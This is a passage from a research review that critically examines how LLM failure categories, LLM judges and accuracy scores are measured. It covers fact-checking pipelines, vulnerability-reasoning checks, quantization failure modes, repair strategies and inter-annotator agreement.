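The larger judge did worse because it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one. One claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, while the 27B judge answered "not enough information". The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the larger model arguably followed it better. Pavlíček and colleagues also developed the prompt with the 9B model, which may have given that model an advantage.

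Extra roles didn't help with conflicting evidence. Across six versions of the Tribunal, only two of 958 verdicts were "conflicting", even though one role was assigned to find counter-evidence. The program returns that verdict only if the auditor accepts findings on both sides. Many claims in this class are misleading even though no sources contradict each other, as in the earlier greenhouse emissions example, so there may be no opposing findings to accept. The Tribunal was more useful as a second opinion. Replacing the 9B judge's verdict with the 9B Tribunal's whenever the Tribunal reached one gave 195 correct answers, about the same as the vote.

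In one test, the researchers also replaced all of the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims. The 9B judge still chose a side on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 9B Tribunal on 38. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the Tribunal found a passage about a prank website called React 365 and returned "refuted". The quotation was genuine but concerned an unrelated story, so checking that a quotation exists doesn't prevent a scoping error.

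A rule against scoping errors can also block good evidence. Another claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the evidence put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three single judges answered "refuted". In the 27B Tribunal, both proposers quoted the figures, and the auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim. But the Tribunal abstained because a rule required the claim to include the period of any numerical comparison, and this claim had no date. An annotator could read everything the models wrote about this claim without finding the cause of the wrong answer.

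### What replacing one component can establish

Calling a fault the cause of a wrong answer implies that the answer would have been right without it. An annotator who judges that a scoping error contributed to a wrong verdict is estimating what the model would have done otherwise, and the label alone can't establish that. One could test the estimate, as with error propagation, by correcting the error in the trace and letting the model continue.

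Because the validation rules act after the judge has replied, the researchers could compare the verdicts before and after validation while everything else stayed the same. The rules therefore caused the net loss of six correct AVeriTeC verdicts. If the researchers had instead counted answers marked "too cautious", they would have attributed some of that loss to the judge.

Replacement can also mislead if the system varies from run to run. With the small stores, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* compared a single search with two methods that could search again. Switching methods changed whether the verdict was correct in 22 cases, but in 21 of them the judge had received identical input, so the extra searching could not have caused the change. When the researchers repeated the single search, the judge received identical input for all 293 claims, yet its verdict changed on 20.

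The Tribunal experiments have a similar benchmark for noise. Asking the 9B judge five times with the passages in different orders and taking a vote changed the correctness of 8% of claims. Replacing the proposers' model alone changed 8–10%, so the choice of proposer had no clear effect. Replacing the auditor alone with one of a different size changed 19–20%. With 9B proposers, the 9B auditor accepted 106 supporting findings and the 27B auditor accepted 68. These differences are good evidence that the auditor's model affects the verdict.

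A replacement is also hard to interpret if it changes two things at once. When the researchers moved from the small stores to the full collections, accuracy on AVeriTeC fell from 65% to 36%. The full collections were much larger and contained raw web pages instead of the annotators' short answers. The drop could have come from harder searching, harder reading or both.

Even a clean result applies only to the components that stayed fixed during the test. The test of ten judge models used an earlier version of the system, without the attribution review. The other three rules raised the 9B Qwen model's count of correct verdicts by four but lowered another model's by 15. That other model often labeled a claim "supported" but rated the evidence as covering too little of it. The coverage rule, which had changed nothing in the main test, replaced 15 of that model's verdicts.

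## What failure categories show that an accuracy score does not

Sorting failures into categories takes far more work than counting correct answers, so it should reveal something the count doesn't. It might show bad reasoning behind correct answers, a change in how a model fails, or what needs fixing in a system. Recent studies test each of these possibilities, but none deliberately included conflicting sources, so their methods are safer to apply to conflicting evidence than their numbers.

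### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

TRACK provided examples of correct answers without sound reasoning. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) look for the same problem in computer security. Models read C or C++ code and decide whether it contains a vulnerability, such as a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released.

In one example, a model correctly reported a use-after-free but gave the wrong location for it. It relied on an outdated comment and assumed that the function cache_remove released the memory, when the program released it a few lines later. An accuracy score counts the verdict as correct, but a developer who trusted the explanation could repair the wrong line.

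The researchers' system, VERA, makes the model fill in a record with four parts:

1. The relevant variables and memory operations, with each variable's starting state.
2. Every step at which memory changes state, for example from allocated to freed.
3. A judgement on each type of vulnerability.
4. The final verdict.

VERA checks this record for eight kinds of error, including missing operations, unsupported assumptions, invented paths through the code, and verdicts that contradict earlier parts of the record. Ordinary programs do most of the checks, and a language model does those that require interpretation.

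To test the checks, the researchers damaged records in 13 ways, such as deleting a step or reversing the verdict. VERA caught every reference to an undeclared path and every reversed verdict, but only 53–68% of errors in the list of variables and operations. It caught between 20% and 100% of unsupported assumptions, depending on the type of vulnerability and the language model used for checking.

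Planting errors is a good way to measure how many a checker misses. This test is much less informative about false alarms, because the researchers excluded any error that VERA had already reported in the record before errors were planted. A check that regularly flagged sound reasoning as an error could still pass.

The table shows how often VERA found each error in ordinary, undamaged records from six models.

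| Error | Records with correct verdicts | Records with incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong variables or operations | 51% | 48% |
| Undeclared path | 23% | 22% |
| Missing steps | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong change of state | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict contradicts the record | 64% | 59% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons, but this may simply reflect how poor models are at detecting vulnerable code. In a separate audit by human experts, four models judged 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions with 46–60% accuracy (guessing would score 50%). If models are mostly guessing, their reasoning should look much the same whether the verdict is correct or incorrect. It may differ more on tasks that models do well.

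In the human audit, the models identified the correct type of vulnerability only 3–16% of the time. This is stronger evidence that the accuracy score misses something than the abstract's claim that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The audit's figure of 55–61% is the share of cited outside facts that were wrong, not of correct verdicts, and most of the models hardly ever cited outside facts.

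When documents conflict, the model could similarly list the value each one gives before answering. A program could then check whether the answer discloses the disagreement, and so detect an unfaithful resolution even when the answer matches the gold label.

### The same score with different failures

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, tested whether this changes how models fail. They ran five models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at 32, 16 and 4 bits per weight, and an LLM judge sorted the 30,000 responses into six categories:

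- No failure: the answer is correct and the reasoning is complete.
- Hollow convergence: the answer is correct but the reasoning is incomplete or impossible to check.
- Premise hijacking: the model accepts a false assumption and reasons correctly from it.
- Shortcut collapse: the model skips necessary steps.
- Overcounting: the model reaches the right result and then carries on to a wrong one.
- Confidence snowballing: an early error spreads through otherwise correct steps.

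Lower precision never reduced accuracy by more than 3.1 points. Compressing the smallest model, Llama-3.2 3B, from 32 to 4 bits lowered its average accuracy only from 60% to 58%. But shortcut collapse rose from 44% to 78% of its wrong answers, while confidence snowballing fell from 15.8% to 0.2%. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the number of shortcut collapses also rose, from roughly 350 to 655 per 2,000 questions.

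Oladri and colleagues suggest that the compressed model skips steps instead of building long chains in which an early error can spread. But the fall in snowballing accounts for less than half of the rise in shortcuts. The rest is accounted for by premise hijacking and overcounting, which fell from a combined share of about 40% to 22%.

The labels are also unreliable. When the researchers judged a sample twice, the two judgments matched for 80.6% of shortcut collapses but for none of the 36 snowballing cases. Two answers that the paper presents as wrong are correct, including 150 miles for a car that travels at 60 miles per hour for two and a half hours.

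Hollow convergence also fell in the same model, from 32.0% to 19.2%. By this measure, compression made the written reasoning behind correct answers more complete, although the paper's conclusion describes the change as an increase.

The rise in shortcuts is still reasonable evidence that a nearly constant score can hide a change in how a model fails. Such a change could matter more when a model is given conflicting evidence. For example, Zahraei and colleagues' faithfulness rate would stay the same if an update replaced a model's refusals with silent inversions.

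### How failures vary with the task and the effort

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Petri nets, diagrams used to represent systems such as factories and communication protocols. Places in the diagram hold tokens, and transitions move, add or remove them. One task is to find the fewest steps needed to put a given number of tokens in one place. Another is to count the different arrangements of tokens that can arise within a few steps.

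The researchers analysed 2,960 wrong responses from 36 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent looked for the first error in each response, and a second agent grouped the errors. A human then merged the groups into five categories, and a fresh agent relabelled every response.

| Category | What goes wrong first |
|---|---|
| Transition semantics | The model misreads the diagram or applies its rules wrongly |
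| Behaviour search | It overlooks a relevant sequence of steps |
| Property inference | It draws an invalid general conclusion |
| Solution aggregation | It miscounts or compares results wrongly |
| Answer emission | It reports a different answer from the one it derived |

Questions about the fewest steps mostly produced errors in applying the rules, while questions about counting arrangements produced a larger share of aggregation errors. As models reasoned more, the sample contained about as many rule errors but fewer search, inference and aggregation errors.

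The researchers suggest that extra effort helps more with high-level reasoning than with basic bookkeeping. But their sample can show only a change in the mix of failures, not which kinds became rarer. They took at most three failures for each combination of configuration, difficulty, task and answer type, so a configuration with 300 failures could contribute as many as one with three. On hard questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong 68.7% of the time at medium effort and 22.2% at the highest setting. If a third of the sampled failures were rule errors at both settings, such errors would have fallen from about 23% of questions to 7%, while their share of the sample stayed the same.

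Koussios and colleagues warn that a model assigned most of the labels, and that there were too many for people to check in full. They are somewhat reassured that no property-inference errors appear on the two tasks that don't require such inferences, but the model could have avoided that label by reading the question, without understanding the error.

The results suggest that when evidence conflicts, more reasoning might help a model find a second document that disagrees with the first, but do less to stop it from misreading either one. To test this, researchers would need a random sample of failures at each level of reasoning effort, along with the overall failure rate.

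### Whether failure categories lead to better repairs

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that targeted fixes tend to remove one kind of error and leave the others. Letting a model run Python, for instance, removes most arithmetic errors. It is harder to determine whether diagnosing a failure leads to a better fix than a retry or general advice.

The most relevant positive result comes from multi-hop questions. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts failed attempts into four types and repairs each differently. The system rewords badly formatted answers, reasons again when the evidence was sufficient, rewrites good queries that found too little, and makes a new plan when the search went in the wrong direction. Across six set-ups, it repaired 12–23% of the failures, while running the whole process again repaired 7–17%. Part of the gain comes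 from rewording answers that were already right in substance. The test also covered only answers known to be wrong, and a deployed system has no gold labels to identify them.

In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had a model write programs for a simulated robot arm. After each failure, they gave the model advice matched to the type of failure, such as a reminder to grasp an object before lifting it. They also tried advice meant for a different type of failure, a comparison that most such studies lack.

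| Help before each retry | Share of 252 failures recovered within five retries |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Advice matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different type of failure | 86.1% |
| One fixed piece of advice for each task | 86.1% |

The advice helped, but matching it to the failure made no detectable difference. The error analysis still had a use, since the researchers chose the fixed advice by finding common failures in earlier data. It may be enough to know how a system usually fails, without diagnosing each case.

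Cattan and colleagues' result with Gemini 2.5 Flash may have a similar explanation, since the model did better when it first classified the type of conflict, even though it often chose the wrong type.

Other studies found small or uncertain benefits. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a retry that included a diagnosis recovered 18.5% of 1,068 failures, compared with 15.1% for a retry without one. At most about 16% of the failures contained correct steps before the first identifiable error, so there was usually little correct work to preserve. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) examined 181 failed attempts to fix Python bugs. Giving the model the history of its failure raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points over a plain retry, but the difference could have been due to chance. An early analysis had found a gain of 18.6 points, but the remaining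 tasks didn't reproduce it.

*ToolRobustBench* (2026) used its labels to predict that a fix would fail. When the model's main problem was choosing the wrong tool, its success rate stayed at 21 out of 30 after it was given instructions about filling in a tool's parameters. This result fits the diagnosis, but it would also occur if the instructions never helped any model.

In the largest test, *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), Jin, Du and colleagues finalized the failure labels before looking at the results of any repair. Error messages and retries rescued 33.5% of execution failures, compared with 18.4% for the best alternative that kept the same model. For failures to follow a procedure, written instructions were not clearly better than other fixes. A stronger model helped most with every type of failure, so choosing it required no diagnosis. In 59.7% of comparisons, no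 single fix worked. Only 11 of the labelled failures came from HotpotQA.

Researchers must count failures again after a fix to find out whether it reduced the ones it targeted. Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, had GPT-4.1 sort the failures of a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, and write advice about the ten most common types. The smaller model's accuracy on new MuSiQue questions rose from 74.3% to 77.3%. The researchers recounted the six largest categories on a mathematics test and a logic test, and all but one had shrunk.

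The recount used the same questions that had produced the advice, so it is much weaker evidence than a recount on new questions would be. One example in the new mathematics prompt even gives the correct answer to what appears to be one of those questions. The categories also contributed only part of the benefit. Across the two tests, the full method raised average accuracy by 4.2 points, while advice written from ten unsorted failures raised it by 2.8.

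### When an accuracy score is enough

Accuracy is easy to measure and reproduce. Once people accept the gold labels and the scoring rule, they have little left to dispute, whereas the share of failures in each category can change with the labeller. Someone who only wants to know which model is generally stronger doesn't need a failure taxonomy. In PetriBench, where a program can verify every answer, the ranking of 28 configurations closely matched their ranking on a broad outside index (a correlation of 0.94), and one common factor explained 91.7% of the variation in scores across easy tasks and 78.9% across hard ones.

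Accuracy can also guide practical decisions. Jin, Du and colleagues compared a small model with a stronger one on 20 labelled questions from each benchmark, then used whichever scored higher for the rest. This gave an average score of 57.4 and cost 36% less than always using the stronger model, which averaged 53.5. Choosing a fix for each task based on its predicted failure type did worse than using the same set-up throughout.

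Models with similar overall scores can differ greatly on particular types of question, and sorting the questions by type often reveals this with less work than sorting the failures. On PetriBench's hard level, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5 scored 50.7% and 50.1% at their highest tested settings. On questions about counting arrangements, they scored 50.5% and 13.2%. The researchers knew each question's type in advance, so they didn't need a judge to find this gap. Cattan and colleagues similarly break down scores by type of conflict.

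A surprisingly low score is a reason to read some of the answers. In the most basic set-up that Jin, Du and colleagues tested, only 12.2% of HotpotQA answers matched the gold label on average, but 76.8% of the responses contained a correct answer, so most of the apparent failures were formatting problems.

Accuracy is enough to choose between systems when the gold labels are sound, users need only the answer, and all mistakes do about the same harm. When evidence conflicts, the last two conditions often don't hold. A user may need to know that the sources disagree, and a confident answer based on a false document can do more harm than a refusal. In these cases, a useful minimum is to report accuracy for each type of conflict and to count refusals separately from answers that leave out the disagreement.

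## How reliable the failure categories are

Every comparison of failure categories assumes that another labeller would sort the same failures similarly. Beesetty (2026) tested this assumption on a four-category taxonomy in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*. The project began as an ordinary error analysis with a clear result, but the result did not hold up when Beesetty checked it.

### The original result

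Twelve models solved mathematical word problems in eleven languages. The 22 problems came from eight templates with different numbers filled in, and the runs produced 2,316 usable records. Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the LLM judge. It received each problem, the reference answer and the model's output, decided whether the answer was correct, and looked for evidence of three kinds of failure:

- Compositional collapse: the model notices a necessary detail, then drops or misuses it.
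- Reasoning drift: the early steps are right, but a later step introduces an error that spreads.
- Format instability: the output breaks a required format.

The judge could find more than one kind of failure in the same output. A program then gave each failed output a single label by checking the categories in a fixed order, starting with collapse, and stopping at the first match. Failed outputs that matched none of the categories went into a fourth, mismodelling. Under this labelling, collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models.

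### How the order of the tests changes the result

Suppose a problem states that a class has 30 pupils, that 8 are absent, and that each pupil present gets 3 tickets. A model correctly calculates that 22 pupils are present, but then multiplies 30 by 3 to get 90 tickets. This is collapse, because the model took a detail into account and later ignored it, but it is also drift, because the early steps were right and a later one was wrong. Under these definitions, most cases of collapse will also count as drift.

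Now take 20 invented failures. Five show only collapse, three show only drift, ten show both and two show neither.

| Label | Collapse tested first | Drift tested first |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 15 (75%) | 5 (25%) |
| Drift | 3 (15%) | 13 (65%) |
| Neither | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) |

The models' behaviour is identical in both columns, but the leading category changes.

The real data were very similar. Of 1,546 failures, 775 (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, and 761 of those had evidence for both collapse and drift. Depending on the order of the tests, collapse accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of failures, and drift for 14.9% to 64.7%. Testing for drift before collapse changed the most common category in eleven of the twelve models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5, which was judging its own outputs. Only 10.9% of its failures had evidence for more than one category, compared with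 at least 30.5% for every other model. Beesetty can't tell whether Claude Sonnet 5's failures were more distinct or it judged its own outputs more leniently.

Four weak models increased the overlap between failure categories. They answered fewer than 10% of the problems correctly and produced nearly half of all the failures. Without them, the share of failures with several kinds of evidence falls to 38.7%, which is still high enough to change a ranking.

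Beesetty withdrew the claim that collapse was the dominant failure and instead reported the share of failures with any evidence of collapse, which ranged from 50.0% to 90.2% across models. That share still depends on the judge, but not on the order of the tests.

Categories for conflicting evidence can overlap in the same way. In FaithConflict, the dataset of summaries described earlier, the response "A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun" fits both the hedging and appended correction categories. The judge has to choose one, so the split between them is less certain than the total number of unfaithful summaries. Riddell and colleagues avoided this problem in their root-cause analysis by allowing several labels per trace.

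### Whether people agree with the judge

Native speakers, one for each language, reviewed 179 of the transcripts. They agreed with the judge almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (kappa of 0.932). All four disagreements involved text that had been cut short.

For the 142 answers that the reviewers considered wrong, they also decided whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. Here the agreement almost vanished:

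| | Reviewer: collapse | Reviewer: not collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Judge: not collapse | 14 | 34 |

They agreed on 72 of 142 cases, or 50.7%. Chance alone would give 45.7%, so kappa is (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09.

To test whether people disagreed with the judge because collapse is too vague a concept to apply consistently, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language label the same 142 cases without seeing the earlier labels. The second group answered "unclear" for 21 of them. On the other 121, the two groups agreed with a kappa of 0.659, while neither group's agreement with the judge exceeded 0.094. People working separately could therefore apply the concept fairly consistently.

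Beesetty gave Claude Sonnet 5 the reviewers' instructions word for word and had it label the cases again. On the 106 cases where the model and both groups gave a definite answer, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the agreement between the two groups. Its new labels agreed with its earlier ones at only 0.197. The model could therefore make this judgement, and most of the earlier disagreement came from the original prompt.

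The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. The original prompt's definition covered details that the model had "noticed or invented", while the reviewers' version covered only details it had noticed. The original also instructed the judge to look for evidence of every kind of failure and to judge against the reference answer, and it contained no worked example. Beesetty changed all four together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The change in definition also means that the two prompts used the same name for slightly different concepts.

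The agreement between the two human groups is also limited evidence. Both groups saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading of the definition. Leaving out the unclear cases also makes the task easier. Agreement falls to 0.467 if every "unclear" counts as a "yes", but barely changes (0.650) if every "unclear" counts as a "no".

Comparing the judge with another model would have revealed the problem less clearly. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with Claude on the 121 cases was 0.333, but its agreement with the two groups of people was only 0.064 and 0.090. Two model judges can misapply a category in the same way, particularly when they use the same prompt.

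### A missing clause that looked like bad reasoning

The judge found collapse in 66.2% of the reviewed failures, and the first group of people found it in 36.6%, a ratio of 1.81. Beesetty split the cases by language and then by set of problems. The ratio was 4.18 in one set, which contained two versions of a single problem, and 1.17 everywhere else.

That problem concerns the percentage of puppies that have spots. In one version there are 900 puppies, and 702 of them belong to Ibrahim, whose dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". Another 99 puppies have spots, so the answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots". A reader of those versions has no reason to count Ibrahim's puppies as spotted, so the answer becomes 99 out of 900, or 11%.

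Models that followed the translated text carefully answered 11%, which was wrong according to the answer key. They mentioned Ibrahim's puppies but left them out of the spotted total, which seemed to the judge like noticing a detail and then dropping it. The judge labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese transcripts as collapse, while the two groups of people chose that label 4 and 8 times. One reviewer, who had not been prompted about translation, wrote that the model hadn't counted those puppies because the text didn't mention their spots.

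No model answered any Bengali or Chinese version of this problem correctly. The failure categories made this look like a weakness in reasoning, whereas an accuracy table would have suggested a weakness in those languages.

Beesetty's automatic check compared the numbers in each translation. It caught a Chinese problem in which "eight vacant apartments" had become "every apartment", but it missed the error in the puppies problem because all the numbers were still there.

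The faulty translations explain only part of the disagreement. With that set of problems excluded, agreement between the judge and the first group was still only 0.180. Even among the set's intact translations, the judge found collapse in 76.0% of cases, while people found it in 28.0%. However, most of those cases were in Telugu, and Beesetty was the reviewer.

Datasets of conflicting documents can contain the same kind of fault. If one version of a test item is missing the document with the second date, a model that gives only the first date will appear to have failed to report a conflict.

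LLM judges may not be good at spotting faulty items. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that work with images and text, people marked 15.7% of 127 questions as badly annotated or ambiguous, while GPT-5.4 marked 2.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 marked 10.5%. The comparison is uneven because the researchers deliberately included extra questions that a judge had flagged. The judges' figures also probably come from a different set, since neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 127.

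### Four checks before comparing models

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates across models:

1. Change the order of the tests. If the leading category changes, report a figure that doesn't depend on the order. This requires only another pass over the existing labels.
2. Report how often categories occur together. The more they overlap, the less a table with one label per failure means.
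3. Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases. An early sample from six languages gave almost equal rates of collapse for the judge (62.1%) and people (58.6%), because the first reviews to arrive were in languages where models did well.
4. If the judge uses a label much more or less often than people do, find the items responsible before reporting the difference as a bias.

For the third check, a second group of people is especially valuable. Without one, Beesetty would have blamed the concept.

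The study covers one self-defined taxonomy, one judge prompt for it and eight school mathematics templates. It includes no documents or conflicting sources, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to the studies in earlier sections. Each language had only one reviewer per round, so the effect of a strict reviewer can't be separated from that of a difficult language. Disagreement about individual cases doesn't prove that a ranking of models is wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The effect of test order, however, can arise wherever categories overlap and each failure gets only one label, although its size will vary.

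### Agreement on other taxonomies

The published agreement figures cover a wide range:

| Categories | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional collapse, yes or no | Two groups of people | kappa 0.659 |
| Compositional collapse, yes or no | People and the original judge | kappa 0.093 |
| FaithConflict's eight behaviours | Five people | kappa 0.869 |
| CANDY's seven flaws in fact-checking explanations | Human annotators | kappa 0.76 |
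| Six categories for quantized models | Two people | kappa 0.906 |
| Six categories for quantized models | Two automated passes | 71.3% |
| Seven hop-based categories | Annotators and an LLM judge | 46.6–92.6% |

The percentages are not comparable with the kappas. For the hop-based scheme, Yadav and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the annotators' guidelines and had it list the hops before choosing a category. It agreed with people on 73.5–92.6% of cases for 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 46.6–78.3% for MuSiQue, the hardest dataset. Most models' chains on 2WikiMultiHopQA were fully correct about 80% of the time, so a judge that always chose "fully correct" would agree with people about 80% of the time. The lower scores on MuSiQue are more worrying because it has more failures to sort.

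For FaithConflict, the LLM judge's agreement with the majority vote of five people was 0.977. The 0.869 that Zahraei and colleagues cite as evidence for the judge measures agreement among the five people. The published kappas imply that only about 26 of the 100 outputs were unfaithful, and those were spread over six behaviours. The results are therefore good support for the split between faithful and unfaithful summaries, but weak support for any one of the rarer labels.

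The study of quantized models shows why agreement between people can't establish that a model judge is reliable. A model supplied nearly all of the study's 30,000 labels, and Oladri and colleagues had two people label 300 outputs. The two people agreed on every case of confidence snowballing, the category on which the two automated passes never matched. All 21 of their disagreements were about whether a correct answer showed enough working, a distinction on which the automated passes agreed 82–90% of the time. Evidently, the categories that were difficult for people were not the ones that were difficult for models. These results don't fit well with the researchers' suggestion that both people and judges do best on categories with a clear sign in the text.

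### What makes a category easier to apply

An answer's correctness is usually the easiest thing to judge. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an LLM judge matched human grades on 98.0% of questions with one answer and 99.3% of those with several. It agreed with them on 100% of ambiguous questions, where it only had to decide whether the model had committed to a specific answer.

Failure categories are easier to apply when they refer to something a labeller can observe. Two people sorted 30 errors made by LLM judges of phone-operating agents and agreed on 29 (kappa = 0.957). *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) attributes this agreement to categories based on concrete, observable behaviour. A category such as "noticed a detail and then abandoned it" requires more interpretation, because the labeller has to decide what counts as noticing.

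Judges without a shared definition of an error can disagree widely about how often it occurs. Hu and colleagues had three language models list every error they could find in the same 3,000 records of reasoning about computer code. One listed 152 verdicts that contradicted the reasoning before them, while another listed 2,205.

Missing material can be harder to notice than a visible contradiction. When Hu and colleagues planted errors in the records, GPT-4.1 caught 86–100% of the contradictory verdicts but only 10–44% of the added or missing steps in the trace. Ordinary programs caught 59–71% of these step errors. Another judge, Mistral, caught nearly all of both kinds of error, so not every model has this weakness. It still matters for conflicting evidence because an answer that hides a disagreement contains no sentence that a judge can quote as proof. The judge has to compare the answer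 with the sources to find what is missing.

Clear boundaries between categories also help, as Yadav and colleagues found when they tightened their definitions. But some categories are hard to tell apart even with a clear test, such as the one Cattan and colleagues used to separate complementary information from conflicting opinions. Because their final labels were reached after discussion and review, they don't show how often the first two annotators disagreed.

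*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* takes some of its labels from the way its items were made. Ambiguous items come from a dataset that already records which names have several meanings, and each document in a misinformation item is marked as accurate or inaccurate. These labels are perfectly repeatable, but a model may not have enough information to recover them, because someone who sees only the documents may be unable to tell an invented finding from an outdated one.

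Researchers could break an interpretive category into simpler questions. If two documents give different dates, a labeller could record whether the answer gives each date and whether it mentions the disagreement. A program could then assign "hid a conflict" from those records. This would show exactly where two labellers differed, but it wouldn't settle harder matters, such as whether a summary treats two political views fairly.

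### When the judge disagrees with the answer key

A judge can also have the fault it is supposed to detect. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges follow a reference answer that contradicts their own knowledge. They replaced the reference with a wrong answer and told 13 judges to grade by the reference they received. In one example, the new reference and the answer both named Lando Norris, but the judge marked the answer incorrect.

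Each judge graded answers that matched either the original reference or the substitute. The table shows each judge's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the substitute was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | With the original reference | With the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3 30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
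| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the answers in each condition should pass, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Lee and colleagues found that the worst errors were rejections of answers that matched the substitute.

When each judge's own mistaken answer was the substitute reference answer, the fall in accuracy almost disappeared on a set of general-knowledge questions. The judges could evidently follow a changed reference, and failed mainly when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Accuracy also fell more when the substitute was a famous person and less for facts that change quickly. This resembles the context-memory conflicts described earlier, with the answer key in place of the document.

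Prompting did not solve the problem. A firmer instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2 points. When the wrong answers were plausible, reasoning first reduced the loss slightly, from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

Random substitutes can be absurd, such as naming someone who never played football when the question is about a goalkeeper. A judge might reasonably treat the answer key as mistaken, although its instructions were to follow the key. Lee and colleagues also say that all the judges share the weakness, which is too strong for GPT-5, whose accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points. They tested the grading of answers, not the sorting of failures into categories.

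Even so, the result matters for any study of conflicting evidence that uses an LLM judge. For example, a judge whose training ended before Spain won the 2026 World Cup may mark a model wrong for correctly taking "Spain" from a new document, even when the answer key also has Spain. It may also accept "Argentina" from a model that ignores the document. The error analysis would then record a successful update as a failure and miss a real failure to update. Researchers can test for this by making sure the sample that people check includes answer keys that contradict what the judge learned in training.
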